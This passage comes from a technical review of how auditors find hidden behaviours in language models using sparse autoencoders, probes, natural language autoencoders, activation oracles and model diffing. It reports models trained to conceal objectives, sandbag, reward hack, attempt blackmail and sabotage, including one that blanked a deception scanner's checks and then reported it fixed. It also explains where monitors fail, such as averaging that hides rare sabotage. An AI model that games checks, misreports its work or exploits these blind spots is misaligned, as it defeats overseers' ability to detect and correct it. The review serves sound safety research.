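where zᵢ is the latent's activity. The auditor ranks all latents by the size of this difference and then examines the top ones. A misleading label can't remove a latent from the list, and a missing label doesn't matter. The lie-detection study by Moustafa and colleagues supports this approach, because their probes learned from the latents' activity and labelled examples of lies, without using the latents' labels.

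DeLeeuw and colleagues made such a comparison with 149 prompts about insider trading. They sorted Llama 70B's responses into those that carried out the trade, those that found it but didn't carry it out, and refusals, which included everything else. They then compared latent activity between the trades and the refusals, using a labelled SAE for an 8B model and an unlabelled one for a 70B model. With both SAEs, the two groups formed visibly separate clusters.

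This test is weak evidence for DeLeeuw and colleagues' conclusion that unlabelled activity can reveal misconduct that labels miss. Carrying out an illegal trade is different from lying about it, so the comparison doesn't isolate deception. The top latents in the labelled SAE were about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. Latents like these would probably also separate legal trades from refusals to trade. A better test would compare two sets of completed trades, one reported honestly to the manager and the other reported falsely.

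### Concealment and confession

A small follow-up to Anthropic's work on hidden objectives came closer to this design. An independent researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. The data consisted of 3,573 pairs of answers, and each pair had one answer that concealed the objective and one that confessed to it in response to the same prompt.

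The researcher ran each answer through the model, averaged the layer-50 activations over the answer's tokens, and passed the result through an SAE with 65,536 latents. With so many latents, some would differ between the two groups by chance, so the researcher divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 65,536, giving about 0.00000076. The researcher reported that 43 latents passed, but that count may be slightly off because one of the five examples listed as passing has a p-value above the threshold.

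A search for "deception" would probably have missed the latents that the researcher examined more closely. One fired on standard phrases such as "As an AI language model", and another on answers that began with praise, such as "That's an excellent question". Both were more active when the model concealed its objective, apparently because it did so by politely changing the subject.

This could also mean that the latents track the style of the answers and have little to do with concealment. To test this, the researcher ran the same answers through the original Llama model, which had no hidden objective. The praise latent still showed about half of its original difference, so the wording explained much of its signal. Another latent showed almost no difference in the original model, which suggests that training had created its response. The answers came from Anthropic's published training data,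 and the latents might do worse on lies the model makes up itself.

The signal disappeared when the researcher averaged over the whole conversation instead of just the answer. The earlier parts of a conversation are the same whether the model goes on to conceal or confess, so including them shrinks the average difference in activations. If the answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, the difference falls to a tenth of its size. Because the researcher averaged the activations before using the SAE, the weakened signal may also have been too small to make some latents fire. An audit that summarises long transcripts with a single average could therefore miss misconduct even if it includes the right latents.

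### The examples a comparison needs

An auditor needs only a word to search latents by label, so they can try this on a model that has never been caught misbehaving. Finding latents by comparison requires examples of the bad behaviour and similar examples without it. Anthropic used matched texts to find latents in Claude Mythos Preview, but the search still depended on someone thinking of the right concepts and on the texts representing them well.

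Most available examples of deception come from models that researchers told to deceive. Luikham compared these with spontaneous lies, which Llama told because the situation gave it a reason to. The directions for the two kinds of deception were related but far from identical, with a similarity of about 0.5, compared with the 0.011 expected by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception identified 93% of spontaneous fabrications, while those trained on instructed deception identified only 16%. The gap was much smaller when the probes only had to separate honest from deceptive answers, with an accuracy of 0.89 for the best probe trained on instructed deception and 0.93 for one trained on spontaneous deception.

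*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) found a larger gap. Its lie detector for Llama 3.3 70B had an overall AUROC of 0.98. The detector separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but could barely recognise spontaneous lies. That failure had little effect on the overall score because only 122 of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test were spontaneous.

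The choice of harmless examples also affects which latents a comparison finds. If every deceptive answer is false and every honest one is true, the comparison may find latents for false statements rather than for deception. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) found that existing deception probes often fired on sarcasm, role-play and actors' lines, where a statement can be false without any intent to deceive. Adding such cases to the harmless set would help an auditor rule out latents that respond only to falsehood, but it wouldn't make up for missing examples of the deception itself.

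## How often auditing agents miss planted behaviour

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion even from the right latent with an accurate label. AuditBench tests complete audits on models with planted behaviours, so its results include this kind of miss as well as all others.

### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 target models from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, four for each of 14 behaviours. The four versions combine two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to disclose it.

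The researchers planted behaviours in two ways. One was to train the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests that revealed the behaviour in a fictional model called PRISM-4. After training on these documents, the model shows the behaviour when its instructions say that it is PRISM-4.

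Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to admit it, using conversations designed to extract a confession. Half of the models learned only from rewritten answers that don't reveal the behaviour. The other half also learned from confessions marked as bad examples, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which made them less likely to confess.

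The auditing agent can always chat with the target, and each test gives it at most one additional tool. It made 16 attempts on each target with each tool, or 896 attempts per tool. An attempt succeeds if one of the agent's ten final guesses matches the planted behaviour.

The SAE tool always runs the same 50 generic prompts and lists the labels that pass its two filters. The agent can't give the tool prompts of its own. If the agent suspects a bias about Russia, it can question the target about Russia, but it can't see which latents fire during the answer.

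Besides labels about grammar, the filters' instructions exclude labels about generic AI behaviour and reject groups of labels about a model's identity or communication style. This removes much irrelevant material, because most of the 50 prompts ask the target about itself. But some planted behaviours, such as flattery, are matters of communication style, so the filters may discard latents that would reveal them.

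### Success rates

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The table compares this with some of the other tools.

| Tool added to chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text that a helper model has begun | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages in settings from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Target finishes answers that a helper model has begun | 51.6% |
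| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get their advantage from the helper model, which writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. Without it, they did no better than chat. None of the three reads activations. SAEs, which do, gave little benefit on any type of target.

Even the best tool missed the planted behaviour in 42% of attempts. Most of its successes were on models trained with synthetic documents, where it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models without KTO training and 82.6% on models with it. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained with transcripts.

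The hardest targets were the models trained with transcripts and then with KTO. On these models, the agent missed the behaviour in 77.8% of attempts, averaged over the tools. It did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The five tools that read or alter activations helped only on the easiest targets, which were trained with documents and without KTO. On those targets, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO-trained targets, they lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

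The current figures differ somewhat from those in a March 2026 blog post, where Sheshadri and colleagues gave a rate of about 37% for chat alone. The researchers found that a mistake in the KTO data had taught some models to end their answers with an invented user message. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

Success rates also depend heavily on the choice of models and behaviours. One of the agents Anthropic built in 2025 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

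A developer can't take any of these numbers as the detection rate of its own audits. The AuditBench agent is told that the target has a planted behaviour and that it should find it. It also gets ten guesses, and in a real audit someone would have to investigate all ten. Because every target has a planted behaviour, the benchmark also can't measure how often the agent would flag a harmless model.

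### When the SAE tool helped

The SAE tool helped most clearly on a model trained with documents, and without KTO, to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool, whose labels pointed it toward AI policy.

The eight failures probably came from the agent, which either didn't consult the tool or didn't make good use of what it read. The target, prompts and dictionary were the same in every attempt, so nearly the same labels should have been available each time. For this target, the agent drew the right conclusion only about half the time, even though relevant latents had fired and had clear labels.

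Other tools did better on this target. Activation oracles, which describe activations in free text, led to 14 successes, and two of the tools with a helper model led to 15 each. This target was also among the 12 that the researchers used to tune their tools, including the score below which the SAE tool drops a token. The improvement from 1 to 8 may therefore be larger than it would be on a behaviour not used for tuning.

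### Evidence that the agent could not use

For the model that cheats on impossible programming tasks, the SAE tool listed a latent for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents never tested for cheating. The label's relevance is easy to see for someone who already knows about the cheating, but to anyone else it fits many other explanations, including that the model is simply good at programming.

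Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce relevant evidence without making the agent more successful. To measure the evidence separately, they showed a second language model the planted behaviour and one piece of tool output at a time, and asked whether the output would help an auditor who didn't know the behaviour. This test is lenient because the judge doesn't have to come up with the hypothesis.

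Clearer labels would not necessarily stop agents from missing planted behaviour. One planted behaviour makes the model increasingly excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm in plain English, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Agents also ignored useful tools. In two thirds of the attempts that offered the raw-text tool without a helper model, they never used it.

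Other tools distracted the auditing agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them spent questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made targets admit to faults they didn't have. On the easiest type of target, Petri lowered the agents' success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11. A long list of SAE labels could distract an agent in the same way, so adding a feature search to an audit may increase the number of misses.

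### Whether the prompts caused the miss

No tool that reads or alters activations helped the agent find Contextual Optimism, the planted bias in favour of Anthropic researchers. With a helper model and a tool that makes the target write the user's messages, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the target and 14 on another.

The most obvious explanation is that the SAE tool's prompts never create the situation in which the bias appears. Most ask about hidden goals, such as what the model is optimising for or what it is not allowed to say, and they don't ask for feedback on a researcher's work.

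This is probably part of the explanation, but it may not be all of it. The prompts don't ask about specific legislation either, yet the SAE tool exposed the bias against AI regulation, so a planted behaviour can evidently leave traces on unrelated prompts. With Contextual Optimism, the dictionary may have had no suitable latent, or the filters may have removed one.

Steering also failed, even though the agent could choose its own prompts for it, so the fixed list of prompts wasn't the only obstacle. The agent apparently had little reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher until the target started generating fictional users who worked there.

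A direct test would give the model the same request twice, once from an Anthropic researcher and once from a researcher at another company, and compare the latents. If a relevant latent fired only for the Anthropic researcher, the tool's prompts would be the likely cause of the miss. If the model's answers differed but the latents did not, the dictionary would be a more likely cause.

Rare triggers are a problem for any audit with a limited number of prompts. Suppose that a behaviour appears in a fraction q of situations, and an auditor tries n situations chosen at random. The chance that at least one of them triggers it is

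P(triggered) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 situations triggers the planted behaviour, an auditor who tries 50 situations at random has about a 5% chance of triggering it at least once. Trying 700 raises the chance to about 50%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Real auditors don't choose situations at random. They can do much better by working out who uses the model and for what, or worse if their prompts are all variations on one question.

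### Sabotage lost in the averages

Anthropic's behavioural audits cover far more situations than the SAE tool's 50 prompts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the company's pre-release audit on five models. The audit was based only on what the models wrote and did, without an SAE, so its results are evidence about auditors but not about SAE dictionaries.

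The researchers trained three of the five models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it. The other two were harmless. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from about 700 starting instructions. In one transcript, one of the sabotaging models was asked to repair a crashing program that scans AI outputs for signs of deception. The model stopped the crashes by making the program's checks return nothing, then reported that the program was fixed.

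On its own, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteur models. A human researcher working from the agent's results correctly classified all five models within two hours and estimated a more than 97% chance that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic.

The agent had recognised the sabotage in individual transcripts. The summary and scores it gave each transcript were almost always right, but the evidence disappeared when it combined thousands of scores into averages and thousands of summaries into one report.

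Averaging scores can easily hide rare sabotage. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts contained sabotage and scored 9 out of 10, while all the others scored 2, the average would be 2.07, compared with 2.00 for a model without any sabotage. In the real test, the harmless models also misbehaved sometimes, which made the difference even harder to see. The human researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

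A feature-search audit that averages each latent over thousands of transcripts could miss a rare signal. Looking at the most extreme transcripts avoids this, as Anthropic did when it searched for the top 1% of activity in Claude Mythos Preview. But this helps little if a model does slightly worse work than it could and each failure looks like an honest mistake. An auditor then has to compare average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this well.

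*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes a blind auditing game from 2025 in which three of four human teams found a model's planted objective, using SAEs among other techniques. Since the teams could also search the training data, the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

### SAEs in a sandbagging audit

A model is sandbagging if it performs worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit at the UK AI Security Institute in which human auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging. The researchers had trained the sandbagging models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

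In the first phase, the human auditors classified only one model correctly. Their deception probes had identified a sandbagging model called Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. The AuditBench agents also failed to act on good evidence.

The auditors didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, the researchers took Goodfire's SAE for the original Llama 3.3 70B, which AuditBench also used, and applied it to the two sandbagging models. The strongest latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal. These were more common in the sandbagging models than in the original Llama, where more of the strongest latents concerned the task itself.

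An auditor might have treated these latents as weak evidence of sandbagging. But on the same tests, the strongest latent in the original Llama had a label about refusing an unethical request, even though the tests produced no explicit refusals. An auditor could therefore have accused the original model of sandbagging too.

Another latent was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". In Cedar, it was more active on the tests than on ordinary chat, by a larger margin than in the original Llama. But the latent wasn't among the strongest, and its activity correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. To see the pattern clearly, the researchers compared Cedar with its original and unlocked versions, which the auditors didn't have during the game.

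Taylor and colleagues remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. They knew which models were sandbagging when they did this analysis, so it shows that the dictionary contained suggestive latents, but not that an auditor would have noticed them or interpreted them correctly. With only two sandbagging models and no blind test, it can't provide a detection rate for SAEs.

### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

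Developers mainly want to know how often an audit would miss a problem that arose by accident. Planted behaviours may be easier to find, because planting usually means training a model intensively on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this and cite Minder and colleagues, who found that such training changed a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. An auditor can then look for concepts that are active even when the prompt is unrelated to them.

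Natural behaviours may not stand out in this way. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected models' unexpected answers to prompts, mostly from real users, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers a short piece of code would produce. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers when the code used the names "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

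The researchers then asked an agent to predict whether a specific edit would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with SAE labels than it did from the conversation alone, and two other tools that read activations didn't help either. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. An auditor who reads latents one at a time has the same difficulty with any problem that consists of a relation between things.

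A stronger agent didn't solve the problem. Karvonen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than the one in AuditBench, and got similar results with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites their work for its conclusion that current tools of this kind give agents no clear gains.

However, the task differed from an audit because the agent already knew the behaviour and only had to judge a proposed cause, while an auditor has to discover that there is a problem. An SAE label could still give an auditor a subject to investigate, even if it doesn't explain what causes the behaviour.

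How often auditing agents miss a behaviour also depends on how it was planted. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless habits, including a preference for Italian food, in two small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that each habit appeared about equally often with each one. Any large difference in detection between methods was therefore unlikely to be due to the strength of the habit.

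An auditor using activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1% of tests on these models. The rate fell to 16.3% for new models trained on the first group's answers, which passed on the habit even though they looked like ordinary text. Detection rates were also often low when the researchers repeated one stage of a model's original training with the habit added, which is probably closer to how a natural problem would arise.

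These figures don't apply directly to feature search, because Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal from SAEs and left them out of the main comparison. Their models were also much smaller than those in AuditBench. Still, the results suggest that common ways of planting a behaviour make it unusually easy to read from a model's activations.

Planting a habit can also make it harder to detect if the process damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 models with the same kinds of habits using the logit lens, which turns activations in the middle of a model into guesses about words. The lens revealed more about the habit in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A natural problem in an undamaged model might therefore be easier to detect than a planted one.

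Damage from retraining is probably a minor factor in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of their retrained models, which kept an average of 95.4% of the original model's instruction-following performance. It may matter more that the SAE was trained on the original Llama rather than the fine-tuned targets, which could partly explain why SAEs helped so little. A developer could avoid this mismatch by training an SAE on the finished model.

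The AuditBench models are trained not to confess, which makes them harder to audit than a model that would describe its problem when asked. Taylor and colleagues point out that real sandbagging could likewise be easier to detect than the planted kind if the model has to reason about when to do it. It could also be harder to detect if the model does not represent what it is doing as deliberate.

AuditBench probably overestimates how often an agent would find a naturally occurring problem from activations, because its agent knows there is something to find and narrow training tends to leave readable traces. The size of the overestimate is unknown, and a better-matched dictionary could offset some of it. A developer who wants a cautious estimate could plant the same problem in several ways, including by training on another model's answers, and use the lowest detection rate.

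## Methods that look outside the dictionary

Several methods analyze a model's activations without a dictionary, so a missing latent or a misleading label can't cause them to miss a problem. They can still miss problems for other reasons, and adding one of them to a feature search helps only if it works in cases where the search fails.

### Probes trained on labelled examples

A simple kind of probe needs only two averages. A researcher collects activations x from examples with the problem and from examples without it, and computes the direction

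v = (average of x with the problem) − (average of x without it)

The probe scores a new activation x by computing v · x and flags it if the score is above a cut-off. It reads the whole activation, so it can use information that an SAE would leave in the reconstruction error. This is probably part of why ordinary probes beat SAE probes on unfamiliar prompts in Google DeepMind's tests.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, September 2026) applies this method to AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported that it had computed a direction for reward hacking from simple synthetic code examples. The resulting probes also worked on data well beyond those examples and caught cases that a language model missed when it read the agents' written reasoning. To find out what the direction represents, the researchers looked for internet texts that activate it strongly. One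 was about manufacturers building computers that are fast only during speed tests, and another was about an image-translation system that cheated by hiding information in its pictures. The direction therefore seems to represent a general idea of gaming a measure.

Probes are well suited to detecting reward hacking because examples are plentiful. Goodfire tested three open models on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. Developers have no examples of a hidden goal that nobody has seen before, and examples of the wrong kind can be a poor substitute, as Luikham found with probes trained on instructed deception.

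High detection scores can also overstate how useful a probe is. In *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, probes detected almost all the cheating by a small model on arithmetic problems, but simple checks of the model's answers did equally well. The model had learned only obvious cheats, so the experiment couldn't show whether probes would catch subtle ones. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* tested agents in simulated household and shopping tasks and concluded that activation scores alone are not enough to control reward hacking; a monitor also needs information about the kind of decision the agent is facing.

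### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. An SAE also encodes and rebuilds an activation, but it uses a list of active latents instead of English text.

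An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries by another Claude model, which has to guess what a language model would be thinking as it reads a piece of text. The main training then repeats four steps:

1. The original model processes some text, which yields a batch of activations.
2. The verbaliser writes explanations of these activations.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation.
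4. Regression adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error, while reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors.

If V(x) is the verbaliser's text and R is the reconstructor, training tries to minimise

Loss = average of ‖x − R(V(x))‖²

This formula does not require the text to be true or even readable. An added penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its original writing style, which makes it less likely to produce text that only the reconstructor can decode.

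The finished NLAs explained 60–80% of the variance, up from 30–40% after the initial training on summaries. Many SAEs leave about as much unexplained, but NLAs can describe a concept even if no SAE has a latent for it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this advantage on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted hidden goal. The model had read synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. The researchers trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer on general text that didn't include the synthetic documents. They gave an auditing agent various combinations of tools. The agent succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

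Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the model's training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) had latents for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA sometimes named the Oxford study. This is direct evidence that an NLA can recover a concept missing from a dictionary.

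The comparison favoured the NLA in one way, because its two parts started as copies of the planted model, so they already contained some knowledge of the documents. A developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage. The choice of layer also helped both tools, since earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there. Even so, the agent failed in at least 85% of attempts, and the NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

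### What an NLA invents and leaves out

NLA explanations often contain false statements. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for an NLA on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or other entities and 24% of claims about details. A more worrying result came from an experiment on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, in which researchers trained one NLA normally and another on deliberately false summaries. After reinforcement learning, the NLA trained on false summaries explained 68% of the variance, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The normal NLA explained 70%, and only 7.6% of its claims were plausible.

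One likely reason is that the explanations usually quoted the last few characters of the text correctly, and the reconstructor depended heavily on that part. Explanations can also be vague enough to fit the general subject while getting every detail wrong.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how well the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could distinguish true from false accounts of an activation. The reconstructor ranked the true account above accounts of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the true account by a single false claim, it ranked the true account higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with just 35 tests the difference could be due to chance. An explanation can therefore contain enough information to identify an activation without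 describing it reliably.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur on neighbouring tokens, which they found were more often true. They also confirm important findings with other methods, such as editing an explanation and checking whether the corresponding change in the activation alters the model's behaviour.

These precautions guard mainly against false alarms. Omissions matter more when an audit finds nothing, and one of the Anthropic experiments includes an example. In a simulated test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The researchers read NLA explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and found the suspicion there less often than in the model's own words. Most of the sampled tokens came from other parts of the response,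 but even the explanations for tokens right next to the written suspicion omitted it.

The reward may be part of the cause. An explanation is limited to about 500 tokens, and mentioning a feature that barely changes the activation adds almost nothing to the reward. An SAE can omit a weak feature for a similar reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also raise the possibility that some information can't be put into words. For instance, a model with a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger, may be unable to name the trigger.

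Auditors also have to skip parts of transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, because generating hundreds of tokens for every activation becomes impractical at that length. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, warn that a regulator who believes the method reveals a model's true thoughts might treat the absence of an incriminating explanation as proof of innocence.

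### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An auditor can insert activations from a suspicious answer into the oracle and ask, for example, whether the model believes what it wrote. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's hidden instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after a given activation.

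The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In one test, 20 models gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. It wasn't trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, so unlike a probe, it didn't need examples of the secret. On a test with secret encoded instructions, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%.

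Like NLAs, oracles can avoid the problems of missing latents and bad labels, but the auditor has to think of the right question. Wording can also affect the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simply rephrasing the question shifted the scores of oracles they had built by up to 10 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often gives a wrong answer without any sign of doubt, because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty. If an auditor asks whether a model has a hidden goal and the oracle answers "no", that is weak evidence that the model has none until someone has measured how often the oracle gives the same answer for models that do have one.

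*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could also reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Its answer would then add nothing to an ordinary reading of the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles use information beyond the text by teaching models facts about fictional people and then giving them only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered questions about these people correctly about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for models without oracle training, so they must have used some such information, though not much. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

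### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens translates an activation into the words that the activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

To build the lens for one layer, they calculate how a small change in an activation at that layer would affect the model's final layer, at the same token and all later ones. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Averaging these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives a single matrix J. An activation x then gets a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

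Token scores = W · norm(Jx)

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. The highest-scoring tokens form a short description of x. Averaging over many contexts brings out what the model is generally disposed to output, rather than what it is about to output in one particular sentence.

The lens still has a fixed vocabulary, but that vocabulary needs no written labels and doesn't have to be learned from rare examples, so the lens can recover concepts that an SAE lacks. On a model with a planted goal of pleasing biased reward models, "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even when the prompt was a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the goal. On a second planted model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "fake",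 "secretly" and "trick" at the start of the model's answers to ordinary coding requests.

The researchers knew the planted problems when they chose which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen "reward" and "bias" in a long list of mostly ordinary words, such as "chat" and "assistant", and might not have noticed them. The results therefore show that the information was available, but they don't give a detection rate.

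A separate experiment found that the words can correspond to something the model uses. When the researchers removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during the blackmail test, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. In nearly all runs, it also stopped writing that the situation was a test.

The lens captures only a small part of each activation. About 25 of its directions were active at a typical token, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions would. A concept that needs several tokens, such as "prompt injection", appears as separate words. The lens also doesn't show how concepts are connected, so, like an SAE, it has trouble detecting a lie that consists of a relation between two things.

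Anthropic's researchers do not claim that the lens is sufficient for monitoring. They found that models can do routine tasks without the representations it reads, and a harmful habit reinforced often enough in training might become routine too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version that discards noisy parts of the average and more reliably reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, but it still gives a single linear readout for each layer.

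### Comparing two versions of a model

If a developer has an earlier version of a model that it trusts, it can look for what has changed. It runs the same text through both versions and subtracts the activations:

d = x(new) − x(old)

Anything the two versions represent identically cancels out in the difference d, so a change that makes up 1% of an activation's variance, which an SAE could easily miss, can make up most of d.

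Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to an activation oracle, using models fine-tuned on a mix of ordinary chat and bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. An auditing agent that read the oracle's answers scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. A higher score required recognising that something was wrong with the model, and few of these models behaved badly outside the subject of their training.

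NLAs can also describe differences between activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to models with secret words and recovered the word for most of the models. They didn't have to train a new NLA for each model, because NLAs made for the original models generally still worked after light fine-tuning.

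A developer can also compare the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* did this for the 56 AuditBench models. For each weight matrix, it subtracted the original from the fine-tuned version and kept only the single strongest pattern in the difference, where narrow fine-tuning seems to concentrate its effects. The method produced large improvements over earlier ones on models trained with synthetic documents, but almost none on models trained with example conversations.

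A second method in the same study compares the two models' next-token scores and amplifies the differences, which can reveal words that the fine-tuned model has learned to suppress. It did about as well as the weight comparison. It also worked without the original model, when the reference was a copy of the fine-tuned model given a safety prompt.

Most comparisons need a trusted reference, however. If the earlier version already has the problem, comparing the two versions won't reveal it. A tendency that developed during initial training may have no clean version for comparison. Real training also changes many things at once, so a harmful change may be one of thousands, whereas the models in these experiments had usually changed in just one or two ways.

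### The size of the reconstruction error as an alarm

A feature-search audit already computes the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, so reporting the error between them costs almost nothing. For each token, the auditor can calculate

r = ‖x − x̂‖² / (average of ‖x − x̄‖² on reference text)

The auditor then flags tokens where r is unusually high, for example above the 99th percentile for reference text of the same kind. The kind of text has to match because an SAE can have large errors for harmless reasons, such as being trained on web pages and applied to code. Since Engels and colleagues could predict most of the variation in the error's size from the activation, a better test would flag errors much larger than predicted.

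The direction of the error can be more informative than its size. If the errors on ordinary tokens point in varied directions, they mostly cancel when the auditor averages them, but a missing feature always adds error in the same direction v. If the feature has strength a and is on for a fraction p of the audited tokens, it contributes p × a × v to the average error. The auditor can subtract the average error on reference text and check whether a large difference remains. The auditor can also train a small second dictionary on the errors, like the one Wu and Che used to find planted objectives.

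Neither Wu and Che's results nor the AuditBench scores measure how well error size would work as an alarm. The detectors that recognised fine-tuning documents used the error, but they were trained on labelled examples. An alarm for unknown problems would have no such examples, so its detection rate could be much lower.

An error of normal size does not prove that a model is safe. Suppose that r averages 0.20 on reference text, with a standard deviation of 0.03 from token to token. A missing feature at right angles to the rest of the error, with a squared strength of 0.01 on the same scale, raises r to 0.21. This is a third of a standard deviation, so no single token would look unusual. An auditor who averaged r over 1,000 independent tokens would easily notice the feature if it were on for all of them, because the average would be about ten standard errors too high. If it were on for only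 ten of them, the average would rise by a tenth of a standard error, which is too little to notice.

The alarm also can't detect misses that leave no reconstruction error. A latent with the wrong label can reconstruct its part of the activation perfectly. The absorbing dictionary, in which the "lying" latent stays silent for some lies, can also reconstruct the activation perfectly, as can two latents that an auditor must read together to detect a lie.

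### Do the methods miss the same cases?

A second method helps only if it sometimes catches what the first one misses, and the evidence on this is mixed. The clearest example is Anthropic's audit of the model with the planted reward-model goal, where the NLA revealed a concept that the SAE at the same layer lacked.

That difference depended on the layer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs about two thirds of the way through the model, the explanations still mentioned individual biases but no longer mentioned the idea of reward-model bias. Earlier research with dictionary features had not found the idea at later layers either. Both methods probably failed there because the concept was no longer easy to read from the activations. An auditor who applies several tools to one badly chosen layer may get clean results from all of them for the same reason.

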